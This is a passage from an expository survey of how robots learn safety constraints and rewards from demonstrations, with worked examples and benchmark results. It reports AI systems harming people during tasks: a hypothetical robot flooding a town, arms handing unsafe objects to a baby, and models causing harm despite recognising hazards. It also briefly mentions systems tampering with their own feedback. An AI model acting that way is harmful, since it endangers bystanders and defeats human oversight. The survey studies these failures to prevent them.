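Here $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected total violation of constraint $c$ under behaviour $\pi$, and the sum covers every task $k$, with the program's behaviour $\pi_k$ and the expert's $\pi^E_k$. In the yard, the policy program starts with no constraint and chooses the shortcut across X. The porter doesn't take that shortcut, so the constraint program puts a violation on X. The policy program then switches to path A, and its behaviour no longer differs from the porter's.

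With only one task, this game can produce the trivial solution. Policy programs usually include some deliberate randomness, so they occasionally visit every reachable place. The constraint program can then widen the gap by forbidding every place the expert didn't visit. Kim and colleagues point out that such a constraint rules out everything the expert didn't do, safe or unsafe, so it is likely to fail on any new task.

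An experiment with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze demonstrated the problem. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one counted as a violation. Each of ten tasks required it to cross from the left side to a square in the rightmost column. Given demonstrations of a single task, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Given demonstrations of all ten, it approximately recovered the real maze.

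The improvement came from comparing the tasks during learning. Kim and colleagues also trained ten separate constraints, one per task, and combined them by taking the average or the maximum, but neither method produced a sensible map. When the algorithm learns from all the tasks together, an expert's path through a supposed wall on one task is direct evidence against that wall.

A shared constraint isn't always equivalent to a shared penalty. Suppose the porter may cross X on at most 10% of trips, and crossing saves 2 points on one errand and 5 on another. The best behaviour on both errands is to cross on exactly 10% of trips. A penalty on X would produce this mix of crossing and avoiding only if it exactly cancelled the saving, so it would have to be 2 points on one errand and 5 on the other. Kim and colleagues' method can handle this because it gives the constraint a different weight in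 each task.

Recovering a constraint exactly takes far more variety than ten tasks provide. Kim and colleagues prove that it can be done with one expert for each combination of state and action, provided the experts are suitably different and each would gain by breaking the constraint. A yard with 100 squares and four moves would need 400 experts. They consider exact recovery the wrong goal in practice, because a robot needs the constraint to be right only in places its tasks give it a reason to enter. They also prove that, with enough tasks, the robot will on average be nearly as safe as the experts on new tasks of the same kind, though it could still seriously violate the constraint on a rare task.

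### Keeping to mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

All these methods require knowing what each demonstrator was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement with a method called CoCoRL. CoCoRL describes each demonstrator's behavior by the average amount of each relevant feature, and assumes that the unknown rules limit weighted sums of those averages.

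Suppose the features are minutes per shift on a steep ramp and in a busy loading bay. One porter averages 6 minutes on the ramp and none in the bay, and another averages none on the ramp and 10 in the bay. A robot that copies each of them half the time averages 3 and 5. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the porters' averages, $\phi$ the unknown weights and $\xi$ the unknown limit, then for any share $\lambda$ between 0 and 1

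$$\phi \cdot \left(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2\right) = \lambda\,\phi \cdot f_1 + (1-\lambda)\,\phi \cdot f_2 \le \xi$$

because both porters are within the limit. Every mixture of safe behaviour is therefore safe, whatever the weights are and whatever the porters were trying to do.

Lindner and colleagues also prove that no larger set of behaviours has this guarantee. A robot that spent 4 minutes on the ramp and 5 in the bay might be safe, but both porters could be exactly at a limit that the robot would exceed. The guarantee holds even if the demonstrators aren't optimal, so it is much more robust than inferring prohibitions from higher-reward paths they didn't take.

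If the features include time spent on X and no porter ever steps there, every mixture of their demonstrations also spends no time on X. CoCoRL therefore keeps the robot off X without inferring why the porters avoided it. Forbidding unseen behaviour is a deliberate safety policy. Kim and colleagues object that a robot restricted to replaying earlier behaviour could do very badly on a new task. Lindner and colleagues answer part of this objection by proving that the loss shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, if the demonstrators' aims are as varied as the robot's future tasks. In the yard, meeting that condition would require some porters with good reason to cross X.

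### Harm that has become unavoidable

Suppose the porter pushes a heavy trolley towards a drop at 2 metres per second. The brakes slow it by half a metre per second every second, so it needs 4 metres to stop. The *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened, contains only states in which the trolley has gone over the edge. But a trolley moving at that speed 3 metres from the edge can't stop in time either. Its state is in the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which safety can no longer be guaranteed.

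Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, prove that inverse constraint learning recovers the tube and not the failure set. They show that a rule against entering the tube and a rule against entering the failure set allow exactly the same behaviour. A porter whose only rule is never to let the trolley go over the edge also has to stay out of the tube, because from there the trolley might go over whatever the porter did. A porter whose rule is to stay out of the tube will never let the trolley go over the edge either, because the failure set is part of the tube. No one can therefore tell from a recording which rule the porter follows.

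Next, Qadri and colleagues consider a program that compares a learner without any constraint to the expert. If $\rho_L(s)$ and $\rho_E(s)$ are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert visit state $s$, the best score for telling them apart is

$$\hat{c}(s) = \log \frac{\rho_L(s)}{\rho_E(s)}$$

A place that the learner visits three times as often as the expert gets a score of only 1.1. The score is infinite in the tube, which the learner visits and the expert never does. The theorem assumes that the expert visits everywhere else at least occasionally, so the score there is finite.

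This is again the trivial solution, which forbids whatever the expert never does. It is correct here only because the theorem assumes that the demonstrations cover every state outside the tube. If the porter also has no reason to visit a harmless corner of the yard, that corner gets an infinite score.

Qadri and colleagues liken learning the tube to learning a value function instead of a reward. The tube is useful to a planner because it shows where the last chance to avoid harm is. But it depends on how well the demonstrator can brake, as well as on where the drop is.

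A test of the theorem used two simulated cars, a circular obstacle, and about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals for each car. Both cars move forward at a speed of 0.6 by default. The agile car can raise or lower its speed by up to 1.5, so it can reverse away from the obstacle at up to 0.9. The less agile car can change its speed by only 0.7, so it can reverse at no more than 0.1, and it also turns more slowly. A simulated disturbance can push either car at up to 0.6 along each axis.

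The true tube was hardly larger than the obstacle for the agile car but much larger for the less agile one, which often couldn't turn or stop in time. The learned constraints resembled the corresponding tubes, with some errors that Qadri and colleagues attribute to gaps in the demonstrations. They suggest that earlier researchers overlooked the difference between the tube and the failure set because they usually tested agile systems, for which the two are nearly the same. The experiment supports this explanation, though it covers only one simple type of vehicle.

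### Constraints from a different machine

A constraint learned from the trolley suits a robot with the same brakes. But a robot that can slow down by 2 metres per second every second needs only 1 metre to stop from the same speed. If it adopts the trolley's constraint, it will stay at least 4 metres from the edge at that speed and lose 3 metres of usable floor. Qadri and colleagues show that this excess caution arises generally when a constraint learned from a less agile system is applied to a more agile one.

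A constraint learned from a demonstrator who stops quickly can transfer to a robot that stops slowly. A porter on foot, for example, can stop at once and will go right up to the edge of a drop, so the learned constraint covers only the drop. A heavy robot can use that constraint if it plans far enough ahead to allow for its braking distance.

Qadri and colleagues also expect excess caution when a constraint learned from a moderately agile system is applied to a less agile one. This can happen only if the less agile system can do something that the other can't. If the two systems have the same controls but the less agile one has a narrower range, as with their two cars, any state that dooms the more agile system also dooms the less agile one, which therefore loses nothing by avoiding that state.

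As a remedy, the paper proposes, but leaves for future work, learning a constraint from each of several systems and forbidding only the states that all the constraints share. For trolleys that need 4, 2 and 1 metres to stop, this would forbid the drop and the last metre before it. That is an improvement on forbidding all 4 metres, but the forbidden area would shrink to the drop itself only if one of the trolleys could stop almost instantly.

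The tube is useful without modification for the machine that supplied the demonstrations. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) build on Qadri and colleagues' theorem to make safety filters, programs that correct an ordinary controller only when the machine is about to enter an unsafe state. They use the learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe, then train the filter on those labels. The table compares this filter with one trained on the true labels.

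| Simulated task | Collisions, learned labels | Success, learned labels | Collisions, true labels | Success, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot passing an obstacle | 0% | 80.6% | 0% | 86.2% |
| Balancing a pendulum | 0.2% | 99.8% | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| Car passing an obstacle | 1.8% | 97.6% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| Quadrotor avoiding the ground | 17.1% | 77.2% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The learned labels worked nearly as well as the true ones in the three simpler tasks. The quadrotor crashed far more often with the learned labels than with the true ones, although a slower version of the training cut its collision rate to 9.3%. Two older methods for learning filters from demonstrations had collision rates of 66% and 75% on the same task.

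In the first task, the expert's trips passed close to the obstacle. The learned constraint correctly covered the obstacle, but it also covered distant open ground that the demonstrations hadn't reached. Yang and Sibai expected this, and it did little harm because the robot had no reason to go there. The constraint would wrongly block a robot that needed to go there, like the spurious walls in Kim and colleagues' maze.

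### Newer methods

Some rules depend on the order of events, so a map of forbidden places can't express them. For example, a porter might cross the wet cement freely but always clean their boots before entering the storeroom. *ILCL* (2025) describes a method that learns such constraints as formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen before or after what. Violations under its learned constraints averaged 7.8%. When the researchers moved the learned constraints to new environments, the violation rates for competing methods exceeded 85.9%, with one exception.

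*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents an algorithm that tries to get more from each demonstration by seeking out informative ones, and tests it on a simulated unicycle, a simulated quadcopter and a real seven-joint robot arm. In the yard, the learner might ask the porter to make a delivery for which X would be the natural shortcut.

A learner can also explore for itself. Yue, Li and Liu (2024), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, define the set of all constraints that fit the expert's behaviour, much as Lazzati and colleagues did for rewards, and design exploration strategies that provably reduce the learner's errors in estimating that set. Exploring in a simulator takes only computing time, but a robot in a real yard might have to step into the bog to learn about it.

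Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, avoid that risk by doing the exploration in a learned model. Their method brings Chou and colleagues' cheaper paths to complicated robots whose dynamics nobody has written down:

1. Using only safe demonstrations, train a model to predict how each action changes the state.
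2. Take a short stretch of a demonstration, alter its actions at random and simulate the result.
3. Add the estimated value of the state where the altered stretch ends, so that a short-term gain with bad consequences doesn't count as an improvement.
4. If the total is higher than for the original stretch, train the constraint to treat the altered stretch as a violation.

Training also uses the demonstrations directly. If the expert could gain by changing course slightly but doesn't, the constraint should block that change.

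Zhang and colleagues prove that an alternative truly better than the demonstration must break a constraint. Otherwise the expert could have followed it, continued in the best permitted way, and done better than a demonstration assumed to be optimal. The proof assumes a perfect expert, an exact model and exact values. In practice the model and the values are estimates, so the method treats each apparent improvement only as evidence of a constraint.

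In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions (the area in both divided by the area in either) averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also learns from fixed recordings. Every method had to mark the 15% of the maze with its highest scores as unsafe, so this comparison mainly tests where each method places the unsafe region rather than how large it would make the region. On five simulated robots, violations were 35–97% lower than with ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE had four times as many extra recordings, some of them possibly unsafe.

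The main version of the method still requires a known reward, and it relies on the model where the demonstrations provide no data. Suppose a steep step on path B makes its real return −5, but the model leaves out the step and predicts −3. The porter is right to take path A, but the learner will still forbid path B.

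## Why silence about a catastrophe is not disapproval

A learner can infer a prohibition when the demonstrator passes up a shortcut, but most catastrophes are not shortcuts. A *catastrophic state* is one whose reward is orders of magnitude lower than any in the demonstrations. People seldom have the means or a reason to bring one about during ordinary work.

Suppose the yard is next to a river, and a third route to the storeroom, path C, goes through a flood gate that protects the town. The walk is short, with a return of −2, but the porter would have to wind the gate open by hand, which takes 17 points of effort, and the river would then flood the town. If $r_F$ is the porter's reward for the flood, path C has a return of $-19 + r_F$. Path B is closed, and the tapes show 10,000 crossings, all by path A.

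A learner might conclude that the porter strongly disapproves of flooding the town. That is surely true of most porters, but these tapes don't show it. The argument has five steps:

1. Demonstrations hardly ever contain a catastrophe.
2. Most catastrophes would be missing from them even if the demonstrator were indifferent.
3. Their absence is therefore almost no evidence about what the demonstrator wants.
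4. The learner gives them a reward anyway, which comes from its prior or from extrapolation.
5. A learner that is more capable than the demonstrator can reach these states, and may act on that reward.

### Would an indifferent porter have flooded the town?

Catastrophes are rare in recordings because nobody stages a flood to collect training data. Even a demonstrator who is indifferent to a catastrophe may almost never cause one, if causing it takes enough effort. With $\beta = 1$, a porter who doesn't care about the flood takes path C only about once in 3.3 million crossings, because winding the gate is such hard work. At 50 crossings a day, that is about once in 180 years. Ten thousand crossings without a flood are therefore only 1.003 times as likely if the porter assigns the flood an enormous penalty as if he is indifferent to it.

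The tapes are consistent even with a porter who quite liked floods. By the rule of three, they put the upper limit on $r_F$ at about +6.9, which rules out a porter who values a flood at 10 points but not one who values it at 5.

Effort is only one reason why an indifferent porter might never flood the town:

- The gate may be padlocked. The ratio is then exactly 1.
- A keeper may shut the gate whenever anyone opens it. The town stays dry whatever the porter does, so the lack of floods is evidence about the keeper. The keeper's wages suggest that somebody minds floods, but a learner that watches only the porter won't find out about them.
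- The porter may have taken the gate for part of the wall and never thought of opening it.

A ratio near 1 is not evidence of approval either, so a learner that was already 99.9% sure that floods are terrible should stay 99.9% sure. The argument from silence concerns the source of that belief, and it poses little problem for a learner with a good enough prior.

Many learning methods have no such prior. Under the update rule from the first section, an estimate of $r_F$ that starts at 0 is still only −0.27 after a million updates, because the model already assigned a low probability to the porter taking path C. If the gate is padlocked, the estimate stays at 0. In both cases, the estimate has little to do with how bad a flood would be.

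This does no harm while the robot is as weak as the porter. But a robot with a motor might open the gate for 1 point of effort instead of 17. Its return for path C is then $-3 + r_F$, and it will use the gate whenever its estimate of $r_F$ is above −1. With an estimate of −0.27, it opens the gate and floods the town because it expects to gain less than one point by doing so.

### Skilled robots trained on harmless demonstrations

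Recent experiments with robot arms show something similar. The experiments use *vision-language-action models*, neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. These networks copy demonstrated actions without inferring an explicit reward, so the experiments test how learned behaviour carries over to unfamiliar hazards, not the arithmetic of $r_F$.

*HazardArena* (2026) reports a test on a real robot arm with five families of tasks, each with two safe instructions and a matching unsafe one. The researchers ran 100 trials per condition. After training on safe demonstrations only, the robot completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. In the family that involved handing objects to a baby, it completed 82% of the unsafe trials. It had learned how to hand things over, but nothing in its training distinguished the objects a baby shouldn't have.

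Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, built 91 simulated household scenes in which following an instruction causes harm, such as closing a microwave door with a cat in the way. They further trained three existing models on demonstrations without hazards, in which babies and pets appeared, but only with harmless objects.

| Model | Episodes ending in harm before the extra training | After |
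|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 1.1% | 11.0% |
| π0 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| π0.5 | 19.0% | 34.6% |

All three also became better at similar tasks in scenes without a hazard. The original models had caused little harm mainly because they could rarely do what the instruction asked. The simulator can't simulate fire or injury, so harm in these tests means reaching a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

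The robot in *HazardArena* completed far fewer unsafe tasks, only 0.4%, once its training included refusals. Its success rate on safe tasks was 47.4%, about the same as before. It could already stop, but its earlier training had lacked examples of when to do so.

### Disasters within easy reach

An indifferent demonstrator would not avoid every disaster. If pushing a button opens the flood gate, and the porter knows this, path C has a return of $-3 + r_F$ for the porter too. An indifferent porter would then take path C on 73% of crossings, so ten crossings by path A favour a serious penalty by about 420,000 to 1, as they did for path B.

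A driver stuck in a queue could often get past it by turning the wheel slightly and mounting the pavement. Drivers know this, and they almost never do it when people are walking there. Recordings of traffic therefore contain a lot of evidence that drivers object to running people over, or at least to the consequences. Some drivers may mainly fear prison, which would not deter a robot.

Even here, a 10% chance that the porter doesn't know about the button caps the ratio at 10, and the learner can infer almost nothing from the crossings about how bad the flood would be. But it does have evidence that the porter disapproves of the flood, and that evidence is stronger the more often an indifferent person would have caused one. The learner can estimate that frequency only if it already understands what the available actions would do, and it probably doesn't understand this for a hand-wound gate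 that looks like a wall.

### The designer who forgot about lava

People can leave out a catastrophe when they write a reward function, just as they can when they demonstrate a task. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes an engineer who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on dirt and grass, and it works. The robot later encounters lava, which she never thought of, and drives into it.

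They propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and ask what it was written for. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights she wrote down for each type of ground and $w^*$ the weights she really has in mind. The robot assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environment where she tested them:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, w^* \cdot \tilde\phi\right)$$

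Here $\tilde\phi$ lists the average amount of each type of ground that a robot pursuing $\tilde w$ would cross in the test environment, and $\beta$ is the designer's reliability. The robot can use Bayes' rule to turn this formula into a probability distribution over $w^*$.

There was no lava in that environment, so the lava entry of $\tilde\phi$ is zero for every reward the designer could have written. The true weight of lava is always multiplied by zero, so the formula gives the same probability whether that weight is −1,000 or 1,000. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, as it was for the fenced patch. This holds even if her reward function explicitly gave lava a weight of 0, because any other weight would have produced the same behaviour when she tested it.

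The exact calculation is impractical because it requires planning a route for every reward function the designer might have written. One shortcut is to treat the robot's behaviour under the written reward as a set of $\beta$ demonstrations and run ordinary inverse reinforcement learning on them. A larger $\beta$ represents more trust in the designer.

### Planning for the worst

Knowing that the weight of lava is uncertain doesn't keep a robot off it. A robot that maximizes the average return behaves as if every weight were equal to its average, so the uncertainty has no effect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample a set of plausible weights $w_i$ and choose the route $\xi$ whose worst case is best:

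$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\, \min_{i}\; w_i \cdot \phi(\xi)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ is the amount of each type of ground on the route. Consider a yard where a new route has a return of −3 plus the unknown reward of some strange ground, and the sampled values for that ground are −10, 0 and 10. The average return is −3, which beats path A's −4. The worst case is −13, so a cautious robot takes path A. As with the fallen fence, the decision depends on the range of values the robot considers, and samples between −0.5 and 0.5 would have sent even the cautious robot along the new route.

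The researchers tested this in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot touched lava. There were four versions:

- The robot can identify every type of ground, including lava.
- Two sensors agree during training, but in the test one of them mistakes lava for grass and the other mistakes it for the target.
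- The robot sees only 50 numbers for each square, and the designer fits a reward to examples of dirt, grass and targets.
- The robot first classifies each square as dirt, grass or target, then scores the label.

The cautious robot reliably avoided lava in the first two versions, and did almost as well with the 50 raw numbers, although nobody had given it a way to recognize lava. Classifying the squares first made the problem much harder for every robot, because lava then has to get one of the three familiar labels, and a robot that has labelled it as a target no longer has reason to be uncertain about it.

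Worst-case planning also requires a reference point for scoring routes. Adding the same amount to every route's score under one sampled reward, and a different amount under another, never changes which route has the best average, but it can change which has the best worst case. If the robot compares every route with its starting position, it will tend to stay where it is when the rewards are very uncertain. In Lavaland, the best reference point was the mixture of ground that the robot would have crossed in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity of the test and training maps, and expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

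The main drawback is that the robot avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. In the yard, if the strange ground is really worth 10 points, the cautious robot gives up 11 points on every trip. The researchers expect the robot will have to ask the designer about such things.

### A robot that preferred mud to grass

Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, applied the same idea to demonstrations. A person drove a simulated four-wheeled robot around a part of a village that had no mud, staying almost entirely on asphalt. The researchers then sent the robot to other parts of the village that had mud.

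Ordinary maximum-entropy learning gave asphalt a weight of 0.567 and grass −0.304. Mud kept its starting weight of 0 because neither the demonstrations nor the model's predicted paths contained any mud. The robot therefore preferred mud to grass, although the driver had never expressed any opinion about mud.

The cautious method considers 64 possible reward functions and measures how uncertain each terrain's weight is, on a scale from 0 to 1. It gives a terrain the lowest weight allowed if the uncertainty is above a threshold, and the average weight if it is below.

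| Learner | Share of route in mud, tests 1, 2 and 3 | Route length, tests 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Cautious, with a uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
| Cautious, with a prior that ranks the terrains | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

The cautious robots avoided mud completely in two of the three tests. In the second test, they travelled over 60% further to do so.

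This success is less encouraging than it looks in the table, because mud's negative weight came mostly from the prior. The threshold was 0.99 and the uncertainty about mud was at most 0.981, so the worst-case rule never applied to mud. With the uniform prior, the method gave mud its average weight, −0.687, instead. The allowed weights were −2, −1, 0 and 1, and the method excluded the case where all three terrains have the same weight. Once the demonstrations had fixed asphalt at 1, the prior alone gave mud an average weight of −0.6.

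Lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have given both mud and grass a weight of −2. The rule would then no longer distinguish grass, which the demonstrator had plenty of chances to drive on but mostly avoided, from mud, which was absent.

### Staying out of unfamiliar states

A simpler proposal is for the robot never to enter a state that is absent from the demonstrations, which is roughly how Lindner and colleagues' CoCoRL works. Other methods discourage unfamiliar states without forbidding them. *SR-Reward* (2025) describes a learner that lowers the estimated reward of unfamiliar states and actions according to their distance from the expert's. This is meant to correct neural networks' known tendency to overestimate the value of things they have not seen.

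Avoiding an unfamiliar route can be a sensible policy. If the route saves 1 point but has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a million points, the expected loss is 100 points, and the robot should stay away. If the worst possible loss is 500 points at the same odds, the expected loss is 0.05 points, and the robot should take the route. Neither calculation uses the demonstrator's attitude to the route. The decision depends on how bad the robot thinks the unknown could be, and it has to get that estimate from somewhere other than the recorded demonstrations.

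Mistaking this policy for a finding about preferences changes what a robot does. If no porter uses a particular fire exit in any of the tapes, a robot that merely avoids unseen routes will leave the exit alone, while one that has inferred that porters dislike it might lock it to help them.

The fire exit also shows where the policy fails. If smoke fills path A, then walking through the smoke, leaving by the exit, and standing still while the building burns are all absent from the demonstrations. A rule that forbids everything unseen would permit none of them. Under a penalty based on distance from the demonstrations, path A may well score best because it looks most like what the demonstrator did.

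The policy excludes more useful options as robots become more capable. A robot that can lift a tonne or work in the dark could do many useful things that no porter ever could, and the policy rules them all out along with the flood gate.

### What people say about disasters

People state their objection to floods in laws, warning signs and insurance policies, so nobody needs tapes of a porter to learn of it. Chang and colleagues took 57 candidate household hazards from such documents as safety standards and insurance surveys, and kept the 17 that a robot arm could cause and their simulator could represent.

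Machines can learn what people find catastrophic from what people have said, including in safety standards. This doesn't justify inferring a state's value from a demonstrator's avoidance of it, because the evidence comes from statements rather than behavior. The statements are also incomplete, because safety standards cover only hazards that somebody has already thought of, and people often leave the most obvious prohibitions unsaid, such as the rule that a porter must not flood the town.

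A learner can fill some of these gaps by asking. In the yard, it could describe path C with the gate already open and ask whether the porter would use it. An open gate removes the 17 points of effort that made the tapes uninformative, so an indifferent porter would refuse only about 12% of the time. If answers follow the Boltzmann formula, a single refusal favours a serious penalty by about 8 to 1, which is far stronger evidence than 10,000 crossings provided.

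Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a system that invents such questions. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator from recordings that needn't show the task itself. It then makes up short episodes and asks a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe. It looks for four kinds of episode:

- ones on which several copies of its reward model disagree, because a label would settle something;
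- ones the model rates very highly, to catch behaviour that only seems good;
- ones the model rates very poorly, to check that it has the right idea of what is unsafe;
- ones unlike anything labelled so far.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started near the goal, so agents that could request feedback only on places they had visited never learned about the trap. Their reward models wrongly extrapolated that it was good to continue past the goal towards the opposite corner. When the researchers moved the starting point to that corner, these agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST requested feedback on imaginary positions all over the square, classified every unsafe state correctly and never entered the trap.

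The test was designed to expose this weakness, and simulated users who knew the true reward answered the questions. To find the trap, ReQueST also had to ask about physically impossible movements, but in a car-racing game it did best when it asked only about realistic ones. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a summary for general readers, adds that a good simulator can be hard to obtain when the world is visually complex.

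### Real people and a cliff edge

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, tried the method with real people in a three-dimensional world. The agent had to eat three apples on a platform without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the simulator. Contractors spent another 10 hours giving feedback by watching simulated clips and drawing a curve to show how good each moment was.

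| Agent | Apples eaten, out of 3 | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer during training than for trial and error |
| Trial and error | 3 | Over 900 before it learned to stay on |
| Random movement | 1 | In about half of episodes |

All the falls during ReQueST's training were mistakes by the contractors while they explored. When the researchers removed every recording with a fall and repeated the whole procedure, the finished agent was about as safe as before. The simulator's training data now contained no falls, but people could still see the agent getting close to the edge and rate it lower.

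That works because a cliff has a visible edge. Rahtz and colleagues point out that there is no such warning when a robot holds a porcelain cup over a stone floor, since the cup is safe until the gripper opens. They also assume that people can recognize an unsafe state when they see one, but doubt this will hold for future systems that interfere with their own feedback without anyone noticing.

The method would fail on the flood gate for both reasons. The porter's tapes never show the river coming in, so a simulator trained on them would probably show the robot opening the gate and reaching the storeroom dry. A porter who didn't know what the gate was for might well approve.

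Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, focus on choosing what a robot should ask about. Their robot first identifies the features of a task that the teacher neglected. It discards whatever the demonstrations seemed to imply about those features and treats every weight for them as equally likely. It then shows pairs of movements that differ in the neglected features and asks which is better. In simulations with a robot arm, this beat a standard method of choosing questions by 13.0% on average after five questions. In a study with 12 people, it also recovered the intended reward better, and telling people which feature to look at improved the result further.

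That instruction has a drawback for catastrophes. A person who attends only to the distance between a knife and a cat shows that farther is better, but not how long a detour the extra distance justifies. Merker and colleagues found in simulation that this sometimes made learning peak early and then get worse. They also showed people simulated movements, because a real robot would need a safety filter that let it display only acceptable behaviour. They cite recent work which found that reward models calibrated on only acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

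### Asking a language model instead

People will only answer so many questions, so several groups now get part of the answer from language models, whose training data includes a great deal of text about floods and knives. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) uses a reward function written by a language model as one possible starting point, which human feedback then corrects. If the feedback never concerns a flood, the model's guess about floods remains only a prior, though it may be a much better guess than 0.

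Other methods use the language model to interpret demonstrations. In *GRACE* (2025), a language model writes the reward as readable code, and the system keeps versions that rate the expert's states above a set of negative examples. Eight expert demonstrations were enough for a perfect score in a simple grid world, but that score doesn't show how the code will rate a state that is in neither the expert's demonstrations nor the negative examples. The researchers suspect that language models have trouble with the long lists of numbers that describe more complicated states.

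*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) uses a demonstration and an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop" to identify which parts of a scene matter, then penalizes the reward model for responding to anything else. On a task in which a robot arm hands over a mug, this beat earlier methods by up to 15% and needed up to 4.7 times less data. But it could make the robot worse at avoiding a danger that the instruction doesn't mention. A correct list of what matters for the laptop instruction would leave out the person's position, so the learner would be trained to ignore how close the mug comes to them. Merker and colleagues take a similar risk when they use a language model to screen out irrelevant features, because wrongly screening out a feature pushes its weight towards zero, and the robot will then ask few questions about it.

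A language model can also look for hazards directly. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) describes a system that shows a model the scene and the task and rejects the task if it could lead to something irreversible. Otherwise the model lists possible hazards, and an ordinary controller steers around them. How well this works depends on the model. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models in three robotic case studies and found large differences between them. The model that best recognized a dangerous situation did not always give the earliest or most useful warning.

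Chang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that recognizing a hazard isn't enough to make a model avoid causing harm. They tested twelve current models that can answer questions about a scene and control a robot arm. Asked directly, ten judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, though a model that called every instruction risky would score 100% on this question. When the same models controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes, and across all twelve, 37.4% of episodes ended in harm. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard.

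Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the harm rate to 30.4%. The models did worst when the danger looked least like an injury, such as when they were told to put a closed medicine bottle within a baby's reach. They refused only 6.7% of these poisoning tasks, and 61.1% ended in harm.
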